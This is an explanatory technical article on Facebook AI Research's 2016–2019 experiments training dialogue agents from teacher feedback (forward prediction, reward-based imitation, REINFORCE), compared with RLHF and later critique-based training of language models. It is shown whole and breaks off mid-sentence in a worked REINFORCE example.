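# Dialogue agents that learn from conversational feedback: the Facebook AI Research experiments of 2016–2019 and how they compare with RLHF

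## Why train a dialogue agent on the replies it gets

A dialogue agent is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Developers usually train one by collecting conversations and fitting a model to them, then put the finished model to use. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers at Facebook AI Research (FAIR) tried training agents on what people said back to them, including praise, corrections, hints and signs of annoyance. Developers of later chatbots mostly used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead, in which annotators compare answers and a model trained on their comparisons scores the agent's answers.

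Four papers make up the FAIR work, and Jason Weston is an author of all four. *Dialog-based Language Learning* (Weston, 2016) set out the problem in April 2016 and tested several solutions on scripted conversations. Jiwei Li, Alexander Miller, Sumit Chopra and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato joined Weston for two papers late that year. *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2016) retrained the agent between rounds of conversation and brought in human teachers. In December, *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2016) let the agent ask a question before it answered. In January 2019, *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) moved from factual questions to open-ended chat. Braden Hancock was at Stanford but did most of the work at FAIR.

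### Training on fixed conversations

Around 2016 there were two main ways to build a dialogue agent. Commercial systems relied heavily on hand-written rules, with some trained components. *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (Serban, Lowe and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual parts: one model predicts what the user wants, another tracks the conversation so far, and a third selects the system's next move. Each part needs labelled examples. For a train timetable service, annotators would label each remark in recorded conversations with the intention behind it and the departure city, arrival city and time established so far.

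The newer approach, the end-to-end system, replaces the separate parts with a single neural network that takes in the conversation and produces a reply. Its developers train it to assign high probability to the replies in a fixed collection. Dodge, Gane and colleagues (2015) explain in *Evaluating Prerequisite Qualities for Learning End-to-End Dialog Systems* that such systems learn to imitate people talking to each other on sites like Twitter and Reddit. Nobody has to label these conversations, but Serban and colleagues estimate that the method needs hundreds of millions or even billions of words. Training a model to reproduce the answers in its data, whoever gave them, is called imitation learning.

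Weston argued that people learn language by using it, not from labelled datasets, and that they learn how they are doing from other people's responses. In their December 2016 paper, Li and colleagues trace the idea to Wittgenstein, who argued that words are best understood from their use in "language games". The analogy with human learning is weaker support for a training method than it seems, because researchers dispute whether feedback helps people learn grammar, as Weston acknowledges. The evidence in favour of feedback comes from students and second-language learners.

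The practical arguments are stronger. Li and colleagues note that after release an agent meets more varied phrasing, a different mix of questions, and special cases missing from its training data. Hancock and colleagues point out that an agent has most of its conversations after training, and that standard practice makes no use of them. They envisaged deployments with at least a hundred times as many of these conversations as prepared examples, although in their own experiments the two amounts were of the same order of magnitude.

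Simply adding those conversations to the training set does not work well, because many of the lines are the agent's own. Hancock and colleagues point out that a model trained on its own output can entrench its existing faults. Training therefore requires a way to separate good answers from bad ones, and the partner's next remark often provides it.

### A film question, answered wrongly

The running example is an exchange from Weston. The teacher, the partner who asks questions and comments on the answers, asks who acted in *Licence to Kill*. The learner, the agent in training, answers "Billy Madison", the title of another film. The teacher replies, "No, the answer is Timothy Dalton."

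The learner's policy is the rule it used to choose "Billy Madison" from the possible answers. In Weston's paper the policy was fixed in advance, so the recorded answers were right at a preset rate (50%, 10% or 1%) regardless of what the network in training had learned. Li and colleagues made the network itself the policy, so retraining it changed the answers it gave in the next round. The exchange can supply two kinds of signal. A numeric reward is a score for the answer, here 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, so "Billy Madison" gets 0. At best that 0 rules out one candidate among thousands, and in the experiments of Li and colleagues it might mean only that the teacher had withheld a reward. Textual feedback is the sentence the teacher says in reply, which here contains the right answer.

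Plain imitation learning uses neither signal. Given a transcript of this exchange, it would train the agent to answer "Billy Madison" again. Imitating recorded answers does no harm when they come from an expert, but it does a good deal of harm when they come from a beginner.

A written reply is also harder to train on than a numerical reward. Standard algorithms can use a reward directly, but an untrained network has no basis for treating "yes" as better than "no". Weston addressed this with forward prediction, which trains the network to predict what the teacher will say.

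### Earlier systems learned from a number

Dialogue systems had learned from live users before the Facebook experiments. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002) describes NJFun, a telephone service built at AT&T for finding things to do in New Jersey. It used reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The designers fixed most of NJFun's behaviour by hand and left the system to learn what to do in 42 situations, each with two options. In some it could ask an open question ("How may I help you?") or a more restrictive one; in others it could confirm what the speech recogniser had heard or move on. That makes 2<sup>42</sup> possible policies, about 4.4 trillion.

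During training, NJFun chose at random in those situations while 54 AT&T employees called it with set tasks. The researchers used the calls to estimate how often each choice led to each following situation and what reward came at the end, then computed the policy with the highest expected reward. The new policy led callers to complete their tasks more often. Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, had earlier used reinforcement learning for ELVIS, a system that let people access their email by phone.

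In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) worked with a telephone guide to about 150 venues in the Cambridge area. A call earned 20 points if it succeeded, less one point for every turn, so a successful call of six turns scored 14 and a failed one scored −6. It was hard to tell whether a call had succeeded. A real system does not normally know the caller's goal in advance, paid testers often gave inaccurate ratings, and real users were often unwilling to prolong a call to rate it. The Cambridge group therefore trained a second model to estimate success and asked the caller only when that model was uncertain. Su and colleagues also noted that people judge better by comparison than on an absolute scale, but they considered ranking pairs of dialogues too costly. RLHF later relied mainly on comparisons.

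In systems like these, the caller's words affected what the system did next, as when a caller to NJFun said "no" to a confirmation question. But training evaluated the policy with a number and did not use the content of the caller's words to teach the system what it should have said. Weston wanted to use that content.

### How a memory network picks an answer

The three papers from 2016 use a memory network, a neural network that reads a list of stored sentences before it answers. *End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) introduced the version these papers build on. To answer a question about films, the agent first searches a database for facts that share words with the question. Its memory consists of those facts and any recent lines of the conversation.

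The network represents the question as a vector of word counts, $x$, and multiplies it by a learned matrix $A$ to get a shorter vector, $q = Ax$. It treats each stored sentence $c_i$ in the same way, which gives $m_i = Ac_i$. It then measures how well each sentence matches the question and turns the matches into weights:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{q^\top m_i}}{\sum_j e^{q^\top m_j}}$$

This formula is the softmax, which converts any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The network next takes the weighted sum of the memories and adds it to the question:

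$$o_1 = \sum_i p_i m_i, \qquad u_1 = R_1(o_1 + q)$$

Here $R_1$ is another learned matrix, which the later papers omit. The vector $u_1$ combines the question with the result of the first reading of the memory. A second reading, or "hop", repeats the weighting with $u_1$ in place of $q$ and produces $u_2$. Finally, the network gives each candidate answer $y_k$ the score $u_2^\top A y_k$, applies the softmax again, and returns the highest-scoring candidate.

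Every step is differentiable, so training can adjust all the matrices together using only questions and answers, without anyone marking which stored sentence is relevant.

An example from Sukhbaatar and colleagues shows why a second reading, or hop, helps. In a five-sentence story, John goes to the bedroom and then to the bathroom. The other three sentences are about Daniel and Mary. The question is where John is. On the first hop, the trained network put a weight of 0.60 on the bathroom sentence and 0.37 on the bedroom sentence. On the second hop, the weights were 0.98 and 0.02. Word counts don't show which event came later, so this version also adds a learned vector for each sentence's position in the story.

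In the last step, these agents scored a list of candidate answers and chose one, rather than composing text. For the film questions in Weston's paper, the list held words from the database. The 2019 chatbot replaced the memory network with a Transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, but it too only ranked existing replies. Its list held 127,712 replies, all written by people in the training conversations.

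Dodge and colleagues chose ranking for their film questions because it makes an experiment easy to score. Ranking also produces some odd mistakes. For example, when asked who wrote the story of *Coraline*, one agent answered "fantasy". It also limits how far the results apply to a system that writes its own sentences, because such a system has no list to search and two good answers may share few words.

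### Two test beds and their teachers

The simpler test bed is bAbI, a set of 20 tasks from *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015). A program moves characters and objects around a small simulated world and writes short statements of what happens. Because the program tracks the state of that world, it can supply the right answer to any question. The vocabulary is about 150 words. Weston's 2016 paper and the human-in-the-loop paper use the easiest task, where a single sentence of the story is enough to answer the question. Weston trained on 1,000 such questions and counted 95% accuracy as a pass.

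The film questions are closer to real use. Dodge and colleagues took facts about roughly 15,000 films and the people who made them from the Open Movie Database. They removed the names from questions that human annotators had written for an earlier dataset, then filled in other names to produce about 96,000 questions for training, 10,000 for development and 10,000 for testing. Weston's paper calls this dataset MovieQA. Miller, Fisch and colleagues (2016) introduced the name WikiMovies in *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents*, for a version that includes raw text alongside the database. Both papers led by Li use that name.

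A memory network trained with full supervision on correct answers got 79.3% of the film questions right, while a system designed specifically for such questions got 90.7%. About 80% is therefore a fairer benchmark than 100% for a memory network that learns from feedback.

In most of the 2016 experiments, the teacher is a script that has the correct answers, six templates for telling the learner it is right and six for telling it that it is wrong. The human teachers were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For the human-in-the-loop paper, each worker saw a question, the correct answer and the agent's answer, and wrote a short comment as a teacher might. The instructions asked for varied wording and warned that Li and colleagues would reject work that overused the same responses. The workers' comments were more varied than the script's. When the agent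 gave a person's name as the genre of a film, one worker reminded it that the question had asked for a genre.

These teachers had an answer key and were paid for their comments. The people who chatted with the "deployed" agent of 2019 were also crowdworkers, told to talk naturally. None of the four papers tested an agent with members of the public using it for their own reasons, although the argument for learning after deployment is about such users.

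## Learning by predicting the teacher's reply (2016)

Weston built ten versions of the same question-answering problem, each with a different kind of teacher response, and tried four training methods on each. All four methods use the memory network described above, so differences in score come from the teacher's responses and the training method. With one method, forward prediction, the model learned to answer questions without any rewards. Weston called this surprising. The result depends heavily on what the teacher's replies contain.

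### Ten kinds of supervision

Each of the ten tasks has a bAbI version and a film version. In the bAbI example, Mary goes to the hallway, John moves to the bathroom, and Mary travels to the kitchen. The teacher then asks where Mary or John is.

1. Imitating an expert student: every recorded answer is right, and the teacher makes no comment.
2. Positive and negative feedback: the teacher says yes or no in one of the twelve scripted wordings, and each right answer earns a reward.
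3. Answers supplied by the teacher: as in Task 2, but after a mistake the teacher also gives the right answer ("No, the answer is kitchen").
4. Hints: after a mistake the teacher gives only the category of the right answer, such as "No, they are downstairs" or, for a film question, "No, it is a director".
5. Supporting facts: the teacher answers a mistake with a fact from the story ("No, because John moved to the bathroom").
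6. Partial feedback: as in Task 3, but only half of the right answers earn a reward.
7. No feedback: as in Task 3, but without any rewards.
8. Imitation and feedback mixture: Tasks 1 and 2 combined.
9. Asking for corrections: after a "no", the student asks "Can you help me?" and the teacher gives the right answer.
10. Asking for supporting facts: the student asks for help in the same way, and the teacher gives a relevant fact.

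The name of Task 7 is misleading because the teacher still comments on every answer and gives the right one after a mistake. The task leaves out only the numeric reward, which Weston imagines as a signal outside the conversation, such as a nod.

A script wrote the student's side of these conversations, except for the expert's answers in Tasks 1 and 8. It was set to answer correctly 50%, 10% or 1% of the time and spread its mistakes evenly over the other candidates. bAbI has 1,000 training questions, so the 1% setting leaves about ten right answers to learn from.

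The network in training therefore never talks to the teacher. It learns from transcripts of another student's lessons, as a reviewer of Weston's paper for NIPS 2016 pointed out. Tasks 9 and 10 do not teach the network to ask for help, because the recorded student always asks after a mistake and the network only has to use what the teacher says next.

### Four ways to train on the transcripts

Imitation learning raises the probability of every recorded answer, right or wrong, whereas reward-based imitation (RBI) does so only for answers that earned a reward. Weston derives RBI from policy gradient, a standard reinforcement learning method that makes each action more probable in proportion to the reward that followed it. Each exchange adds $r \log p(a)$ to the quantity that training maximises, where $p(a)$ is the network's probability for the recorded answer $a$ and $r$ is the reward. Here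 $r$ is always 1 or 0 and the recorded answers never change, so the method reduces to ordinary imitation of the rewarded answers.

RBI does not use the teacher's words. The answer "Billy Madison" receives no reward, so RBI discards the whole exchange, including the teacher's sentence naming Timothy Dalton. Forward prediction (FP) uses the exchange by training the network to predict that sentence from the question and the student's answer. Researchers had already used forward models to control robot arms and vehicles and to predict frames of Atari games, but Weston knew of no earlier use in dialogue.

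A network could become good at predicting replies without becoming any better at answering questions. Weston's design makes the two depend on each other. The network computes $u_2$, its summary of the question and the stored sentences, exactly as before and without access to the student's answer. FP then removes the final step, which scored the candidate answers, and puts another round of attention in its place, this time over the candidates $y_1, \dots, y_C$:

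$$p_i^3 = \frac{e^{u_2^\top A y_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_2^\top A y_j}}, \qquad o_3 = \sum_i p_i^3\,\bigl(A y_i + \beta^*[a = y_i]\bigr)$$

The bracket $[a = y_i]$ equals 1 for the answer the student gave and 0 for every other candidate. The vector $\beta^*$, which the network learns along with its matrices, therefore marks the student's answer. One more learned matrix combines the result with the earlier summary, and a softmax over the possible replies gives each reply $\bar{x}_k$ a predicted probability $\hat{x}_k$:

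$$u_3 = R_3(o_3 + u_2), \qquad \hat{x}_k = \frac{e^{u_3^\top A \bar{x}_k}}{\sum_j e^{u_3^\top A \bar{x}_j}}$$

Training raises the probability the network assigns to the teacher's actual reply. If there are too many possible replies to score, the network scores a random sample that always includes the actual one.

The attention weights $p_i^3$ equal the original network's answer probabilities, since both come from the scores $u_2^\top A y_i$. Adjusting them to predict replies better therefore also changes how the network answers. After training, Weston removes the added layers, restores the original last step, and has the network answer questions directly.

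The fourth method, RBI+FP, trains two networks with shared weights. For each recorded answer, it takes one training step to imitate the answer, if the answer earned a reward, and one to predict the teacher's reply.

### Why predicting "yes" takes the right answer

Suppose the teacher asks who acted in *Licence to Kill* and there are three candidates: Timothy Dalton, Billy Madison and Darren McGavin. A partly trained network gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The vector $o_3$ is then

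$$o_3 = 0.8\,A y_1 + 0.1\,A y_2 + 0.1\,A y_3 + p_a \beta^*$$

where $p_a$ is the network's probability for the answer the student gave. If the student said "Timothy Dalton", $o_3$ contains $0.8\,\beta^*$. If the student said "Billy Madison", it contains $0.1\,\beta^*$. Nothing else in the sum changes, so the later layers can learn that a large amount of $\beta^*$ goes with "yes" and a small amount with "no".

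An untrained network might give each candidate a probability of one third. Then $o_3$ contains a third of $\beta^*$ whatever the student said, and the network can do no better than predict "yes" as often as the teacher says it overall. If the network instead gives 0.8 to Billy Madison, a wrong answer, and 0.1 to each of the others, $o_3$ contains $0.1\,\beta^*$ both after "Timothy Dalton", when the teacher says yes, and after "Darren McGavin", when the teacher says no. To tell these cases apart, the network has to give the right answer a different probability from the wrong ones.

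Corrections push the network towards the right answer more directly. The same matrix $A$ converts answers and replies into vectors, so moving weight to Timothy Dalton puts more of his name's vector into $o_3$. That raises the score of any reply that contains his name, including "No, the answer is Timothy Dalton."

### Results on stories and films

The table shows the percentage of bAbI test questions each method got right. The three numbers in each cell are the results when 50%, 10% and 1% of the recorded answers were right.

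| Task | RBI+FP | FP | RBI | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Expert student | 99 / 99 / 100 | 23 / 30 / 29 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| 2. Yes or no | 99 / 92 / 96 | 93 / 54 / 30 | 99 / 92 / 91 | 79 / 28 / 21 |
| 3. Answers supplied | 99 / 100 / 98 | 99 / 96 / 99 | 99 / 96 / 92 | 83 / 37 / 25 |
| 4. Hints | 99 / 100 / 100 | 97 / 99 / 66 | 99 / 91 / 90 | 85 / 23 / 22 |
| 5. Supporting facts | 100 / 99 / 100 | 98 / 99 / 100 | 100 / 96 / 83 | 84 / 24 / 27 |
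| 6. Half the rewards | 99 / 100 / 99 | 100 / 100 / 99 | 98 / 81 / 59 | 90 / 22 / 22 |
| 7. No rewards | 98 / 99 / 99 | 100 / 98 / 99 | 20 / 22 / 29 | 90 / 34 / 19 |
| 8. Expert mixed with feedback | 99 / 98 / 97 | 28 / 64 / 67 | 99 / 98 / 98 | 90 / 89 / 82 |
| 9. Asking for corrections | 95 / 90 / 84 | 23 / 15 / 21 | 99 / 89 / 83 | 85 / 30 / 22 |
| 10. Asking for facts | 97 / 95 / 91 | 23 / 30 / 48 | 99 / 96 / 84 | 86 / 25 / 26 |

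By the 95% standard, RBI+FP passed ten, eight and eight of the ten tasks at the three accuracy levels. RBI alone passed nine, five and two, FP alone passed five, five and four, and imitation passed only Task 1. Imitation still does fairly well when half of the recorded answers are right, because the wrong answers are spread over many candidates, so the right answer is still the most common. When only 10% of the recorded answers are right, that advantage is mostly gone.

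RBI does well on these stories even with about ten rewarded answers to imitate, but not on the film questions. With roughly 960 right answers among 96,000 film questions in the 1% setting, RBI scored 27% on Task 3, only a little above the 21–22% it scored on Task 7, where it had no rewarded answers. FP scored 58% on the same version of Task 3. Over the ten film tasks, RBI+FP averaged 69%, 60% and 50% at the three accuracy levels, compared with 52%, 45% and 40% for FP and 52%, 38% and 34% for RBI.

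FP alone sometimes beat RBI+FP. On the film questions with 1% accuracy, it did so on Tasks 4, 7 and 9, by 42% to 32% on the task with hints. RBI+FP also fell short of full supervision. The best film score on Task 3 was 69%, compared with 80% for imitating an expert, even though the Task 3 transcript contains the right answer to every question, from either the student or the teacher. A reviewer of Weston's paper asked whether this was because a sentence like "No, the answer is kitchen" presents the answer less directly than the bare word "kitchen".

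FP scores at chance in Task 1, where the teacher never comments and FP has no reply to predict. Comments are also missing from part of the data in Task 8. In Tasks 9 and 10, the student's request for help comes between the question and the useful reply, and Weston blames this separation for FP's low scores. The separation cannot fully explain them, because FP scored 67% on the film version of Task 9 at the 50% setting, its best film result.

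Small differences in bAbI scores mean little because Weston's reviewers noted that RBI on Task 7 and FP on Task 1 should both perform at chance, yet their scores range from 20% to 30%, and the paper gives no error estimates. Another reviewer considered RBI too weak a baseline, since it discards the corrections. The scripted teacher phrases its corrections so regularly that a simple rule could extract the answers and add them to the training data. The paper doesn't compare FP with this method, so it doesn't show how much FP gains over extracting the answers by rule. FP does have the advantage that it needs no hand-written rule and can also use hints and explanations.

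### Learning without a reward

Task 7 is the main evidence that FP needs no reward. Without rewards, FP scored 98–100% on bAbI and 53–60% on the film questions, while RBI, which had no rewarded answers to imitate, stayed at chance. But the teacher in Task 7 gives the right answer after every mistake, so in the 1% setting about 99 replies out of 100 contain it. These scores show that FP can learn from corrections, but a network that reads the right answer in nearly every reply has almost as much information as one that imitates an expert.

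Task 2 is a stricter test because the teacher's replies contain only a yes or a no, and FP again ignores the rewards. As the recorded answers got worse, FP scored 93%, 54% and 30% on bAbI and 48%, 34% and 24% on the film questions. So it learned from approval and disapproval alone, but only if the student was right fairly often. When only 1% of the recorded answers were right, it learned next to nothing.

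Even the 93% depends on how the script makes mistakes. Weston repeated the 50% experiment on bAbI with a student whose wrong answers were "bathroom" half the time, and FP fell to 68%. A real agent is more like this second student, because it tends to repeat the same mistakes. Li and colleagues later found that FP could collapse to a single answer during repeated training if one kind of reply dominated.

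One reviewer of Weston's paper objected that "right" and "correct" are themselves a kind of reward signal, and that users do not always say such things. The objection is fair as regards the information in the data, since someone has judged each answer, whether with a number or a word. With FP, though, nobody has to tell the network which words express approval. Another reviewer proposed testing this with more templates, longer replies, and feedback hidden inside other remarks. The published experiments used only the scripted templates.

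FP can learn to give right answers even though nothing marks "yes" as better than "no". Weston's explanation is that a network cannot predict the verdict unless it has the right answer. Strictly, it only has to separate the right answer from the wrong ones, and it could do so the wrong way round. In the example above, the network could give the right answer, Timothy Dalton, a probability of 0 and the other two candidates 0.5 each. It would then predict "yes" when $\beta^*$ was absent and "no" when half of $\beta^*$ was present. These predictions would be correct, but the network would answer every question wrongly once the added layers were removed.

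More candidates make the reversed solution less effective. If the network puts all its probability on the right answer, the amount of $\beta^*$ differs by 1 between right and wrong answers. If it gives the right answer zero probability and spreads the rest evenly over the other candidates, the difference is only $1/(C-1)$, or 0.2 with six candidates. With two candidates, both solutions give a difference of 1, so replies of yes and no alone don't favor either solution.

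Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, studied the same ambiguity for a different algorithm and proved when learning without an explicit reward can succeed. Their agent learns a policy $\pi$ together with a decoder $\psi$, which estimates from the feedback whether an answer was right. It looks for the pair with the largest gap in decoded success between the policy's answers and random ones. If the feedback depends only on whether the answer was right, the gap equals

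$$\bigl(V(\pi) - V(\pi_{\text{random}})\bigr)\,\Delta\psi$$

Here $V$ is the share of right answers, and $\Delta\psi$ is how much higher the decoder's average output is after a right answer than after a wrong one. If the policy always answers wrongly and the decoder mistakes disapproval for approval, both factors are negative and their product is positive. With ten possible answers, the best correct solution scores 0.9 and the reversed one 0.1, so the agent can find the correct one. With two possible answers, both solutions score 0.5 and the agent cannot tell them apart, so the method requires that random answers be wrong more often than right.

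Task 2 comes close to these conditions because the wording of the teacher's yes or no does not depend on the question. Corrections do depend on the question, which *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) allows as long as the feedback does not also vary with which wrong answer the agent gave. "No, the answer is Timothy Dalton" fits this rule because the teacher would say it after any wrong answer to that question. The crowdworker's reminder that a question had asked for a genre breaks the rule because it responds to one particular kind of mistake.

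### Predicting critiques with large language models

A large language model distinguishes praise from criticism before any training on feedback, so the reversed solution is less of a risk. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) relies on this ability and swaps the roles of answer and feedback in forward prediction. The model learns to produce an answer from the question and the feedback that the answer received. Developers can then ask it for an answer that would receive favourable feedback, but they have to choose what counts as favourable.

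FP is easy to restate for a language model. Given a question $x$ and an answer $y$, the model learns to write the critique $c$ that followed, which means maximising $\log p(c \mid x, y)$. But this loses the link in Weston's design between predicting critiques and choosing answers, because a language model writes its answers word by word and has no list of candidates to attend to. Predicting critiques affects its answers only because both tasks use the same weights.

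*Reasons to Reject?* (2023) included this method as a baseline and described it as relying only on the hope that practice at judging would improve the model's answers. The method performed poorly. GPT-4 judged the trained model's answers better than those of DaVinci003, an older OpenAI model, 7.11% of the time in one experiment and 33.21% in another that started from a chat model.

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, got much better results on mathematics. They took 50,000 questions with existing answers, had GPT-4o write a critique of each answer, and trained models of about 7 billion parameters to produce the critiques. When tested, the models answered questions directly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six sets of mathematics problems rose from 37.8% to 57.1%, compared with 50.4% when the same model was trained to imitate GPT-4o's own answers to those questions. For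 two other models, training on critiques scored 3.5 and 10.4 points higher than the best form of imitation.

This experiment resembles FP without rewards. The answers came from a fixed collection, and GPT-4o judged about 56% of them correct, close to Weston's 50% setting. Wang and colleagues checked 50 of the critiques by hand and found inaccuracies in roughly 20%. Adding 50,000 examples of good answers to imitate lowered the average to 54.8%, whereas in Weston's 2016 experiments imitation and forward prediction usually worked better together. These models could also solve many of the problems before training, while the memory network began with no knowledge.

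Weston described forward prediction broadly as predicting how the world changes after an action, with the teacher's reply as one case. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) applies the general version to language models that act as agents, for example on websites. After the agent enters an invalid date in a form, the next state of the page contains an error message, and the model learns to predict that state with the same weights it uses to choose actions. The model learns these predictions as a warm-up before policy training.

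The most direct successor to the 2016 method appeared in February 2026. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, start from the problem that a reward gives a language model one bit of information about a long answer. They want critiques during training to improve the model's first attempt at a question later, when no critique is available. In what they call feedback modelling, the model answers, receives a critique, and tries again, and training adds a loss for failing to predict the critique:

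$$\ell_{\text{FM}} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_h -\log p_\pi(c_h \mid x_h, y_h)\Bigr], \qquad \text{maximise } J(\pi) - \lambda\,\ell_{\text{FM}}$$

The index $h$ counts attempts, $J$ is the expected total reward over them, and $\lambda$ controls the weight of the critiques. Song and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.2. The same model $\pi$ writes the answers and, with a different prompt, predicts the critiques. The answer $y_h$ is a fixed input to $\ell_{\text{FM}}$, so this part of the training is ordinary supervised learning on the words of the critique.

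The learner was Llama-3.1-8B, and a far larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote critiques of up to 200 words, each ending with a statement of whether the attempt was correct. Song and colleagues compared feedback modelling with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question, using rewards alone. They also tested self-distillation, in which the model makes a second attempt after reading the critique and is then trained to make that second answer more likely when it sees only the original question. Each second answer is weighted by its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. Others have tried self-distillation on messages from real users.

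All the scores below are for first attempts without a critique. They are percentages, except for the story-writing test LitBench, which uses a scale from 1 to 10.

| Test | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix (distances in a grid) | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
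| Shortest Path (routes in a grid) | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME24 (harder competition problems) | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| LitBench | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains are large on two of the three puzzles and on story writing, and modest on competition mathematics. On AIME24, which has 30 problems, the advantage over GRPO is less than one problem. The two-attempt version of GRPO also shows the model the critique before its second attempt, but on most tests this improves the first attempt only a little. Seeing feedback during training is therefore not enough unless the training also teaches the model to use it in advance.

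Song and colleagues explain the advantage with a calculation that also fits Weston's 1% setting. If a model succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$, estimating even one component of the direction in which to adjust it takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ attempts, whereas a critique follows every attempt, including failures. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that learning to predict critiques changes parts of the model's internal representation that rare rewards barely affect. They do not prove that these changes improve its answers, so the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

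Song and colleagues cite the papers by Weston and by Li and colleagues as earlier work on "forward prediction" in dialogue, and present combining it with reinforcement learning as their own contribution. RBI+FP had already used rewards and replies together, but only on fixed transcripts. In the 2026 experiments, the model learns from its own answers, which change as it improves. Feedback modelling always runs alongside a reward, so the experiments don't show whether critiques would be enough without one.

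The content of the critiques matters here, as it did in 2016. In one Shortest Path example, the learner answers that no route exists, and the critique lists the squares of a valid route, much as the teacher in Task 7 gives the answer. When Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, self-distillation did worse on both the logic puzzles and MATH500. They report no such test for feedback modelling, although that test would have been the closest counterpart to Task 2.

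Training on critiques also gave the model some ability to critique its own answers. Song and colleagues had it critique and revise its answers for up to five rounds. Its answers improved more than those of models trained on rewards alone, but the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

No person wrote any of the critiques in these experiments, and some of the improvement may just be knowledge passed from a 235-billion-parameter model to an 8-billion-parameter one. Song and colleagues expect feedback from real users to be noisier and more subjective, and to need filtering before a model can learn from it.

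## Numeric rewards and written feedback from human teachers (2016–2017)

Weston's network learned from a scripted student's answers. In *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop*, which Li and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2017, the network answered the questions itself and learned from the replies. They ran this loop for several rounds with a scripted teacher, then collected comments from people on 10,000 of the network's answers.

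### When the agent's answers become its training data

In each exchange, the teacher asks a question from a fixed list, the agent answers, and the teacher replies with a sentence, a reward or both. The agent then updates its network and uses the new version to answer further questions. The agent's answers don't affect which question comes next, so it never has to work out which of several earlier actions earned a reward. This makes the problem close to a contextual bandit, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning.

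Weston's scripted student had every right answer and was programmed to give some wrong ones. Even when it was right only 10% of the time, its right answers covered every kind of question. An untrained network's answers may be far less varied. If it answers "kitchen" to nearly every question about the bAbI stories, it earns rewards only when "kitchen" is correct, and training it to imitate those rewarded answers makes it say "kitchen" even more. The data also changes as the agent improves, because a better agent receives more praise and fewer corrections.

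Updating the agent after every answer is awkward when the teachers are people, because many workers talk to copies of the agent at the same time and developers would have to keep the copies synchronised. It is easier to let one version answer a large batch of questions and then update it. But the agent then learns from answers an older version of itself gave, which some reinforcement learning methods need extra terms to correct for. Li and colleagues found that batch size made little difference, so they also tried the largest batch possible. The agent answered every training question, trained on the replies until it stopped improving, and then answered all the questions again.

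Most of their simulations use Task 6 from Weston's list. In this task, the teacher says yes to a right answer and gives the correct answer after a mistake, but gives a reward for only half of the right answers.

### Learning from a reward of 1 or 0

Reward-based imitation (RBI) trains only on rewarded answers, so the agent has to give a right answer before it can learn from one. Li and colleagues added random exploration to help it find right answers. The agent gives a random answer with probability ε and its best guess otherwise.

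If the network had three candidate answers to the earlier question about *Licence to Kill*, it might give Timothy Dalton, the right answer, a probability of 0.4, Billy Madison 0.5 and Darren McGavin 0.1. Without exploration, the agent would answer "Billy Madison" every time and never earn a reward, so RBI would learn nothing from this question. With ε at 0.3, the agent would pick at random among the three in 30% of exchanges, so it would say "Timothy Dalton" in one exchange out of ten and could learn from the reward. In the simulations with frequent updates, RBI without exploration could get stuck on a subset of the answers in this way.

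REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, also learns from answers that earn nothing. It changes the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected reward $J$, which it estimates from a single answer $a$:

$$\nabla J(\theta) \approx (r - b)\,\nabla \log p(a)$$

Here $p(a)$ is the probability the network gave to the answer, $r$ is the reward, and $b$ is the baseline, or predicted reward. The update makes the answer more likely if $r$ is higher than $b$, and less likely if it is lower. A separate linear regression predicts $b$ from the memory network's final summary of the question and the stored sentences. The regression is trained to reduce the squared difference between $b$ and $r$, and its errors are not used to update the memory network. REINFORCE needs no ε, because the agent samples its answers from its own probabilities. In the example, it would say "Timothy Dalton"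 four times in ten.

To see the effect of one update, suppose the network can adjust each candidate's score directly. The derivative of $\log p(a)$ with respect to a candidate's score is $1 - p$ for the answer given and $-p$ for every other candidate, where $p$ is that candidate's probability. Let the baseline be 0.4, the average reward an agent sampling from these probabilities would earn if the teacher rewarded every right answer.

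If the agent says "Timothy Dalton" and earns 1, the factor $r - b$ is 0.6. The three scores change by $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$ for Timothy Dalton, $0.6 \times (-0.5) = -0.30$ for Billy Madison and $0.6 \times (-0.1) = -0.06$ for Darren McGavin. If it says "Billy Madison" and earns 0, the factor is $-0.4$. Billy Madison's score falls by $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.20$, while Timothy Dalton's rises by $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$ and Darren McGavin's by $0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.04$. The softmax turns the new scores into these probabilities:

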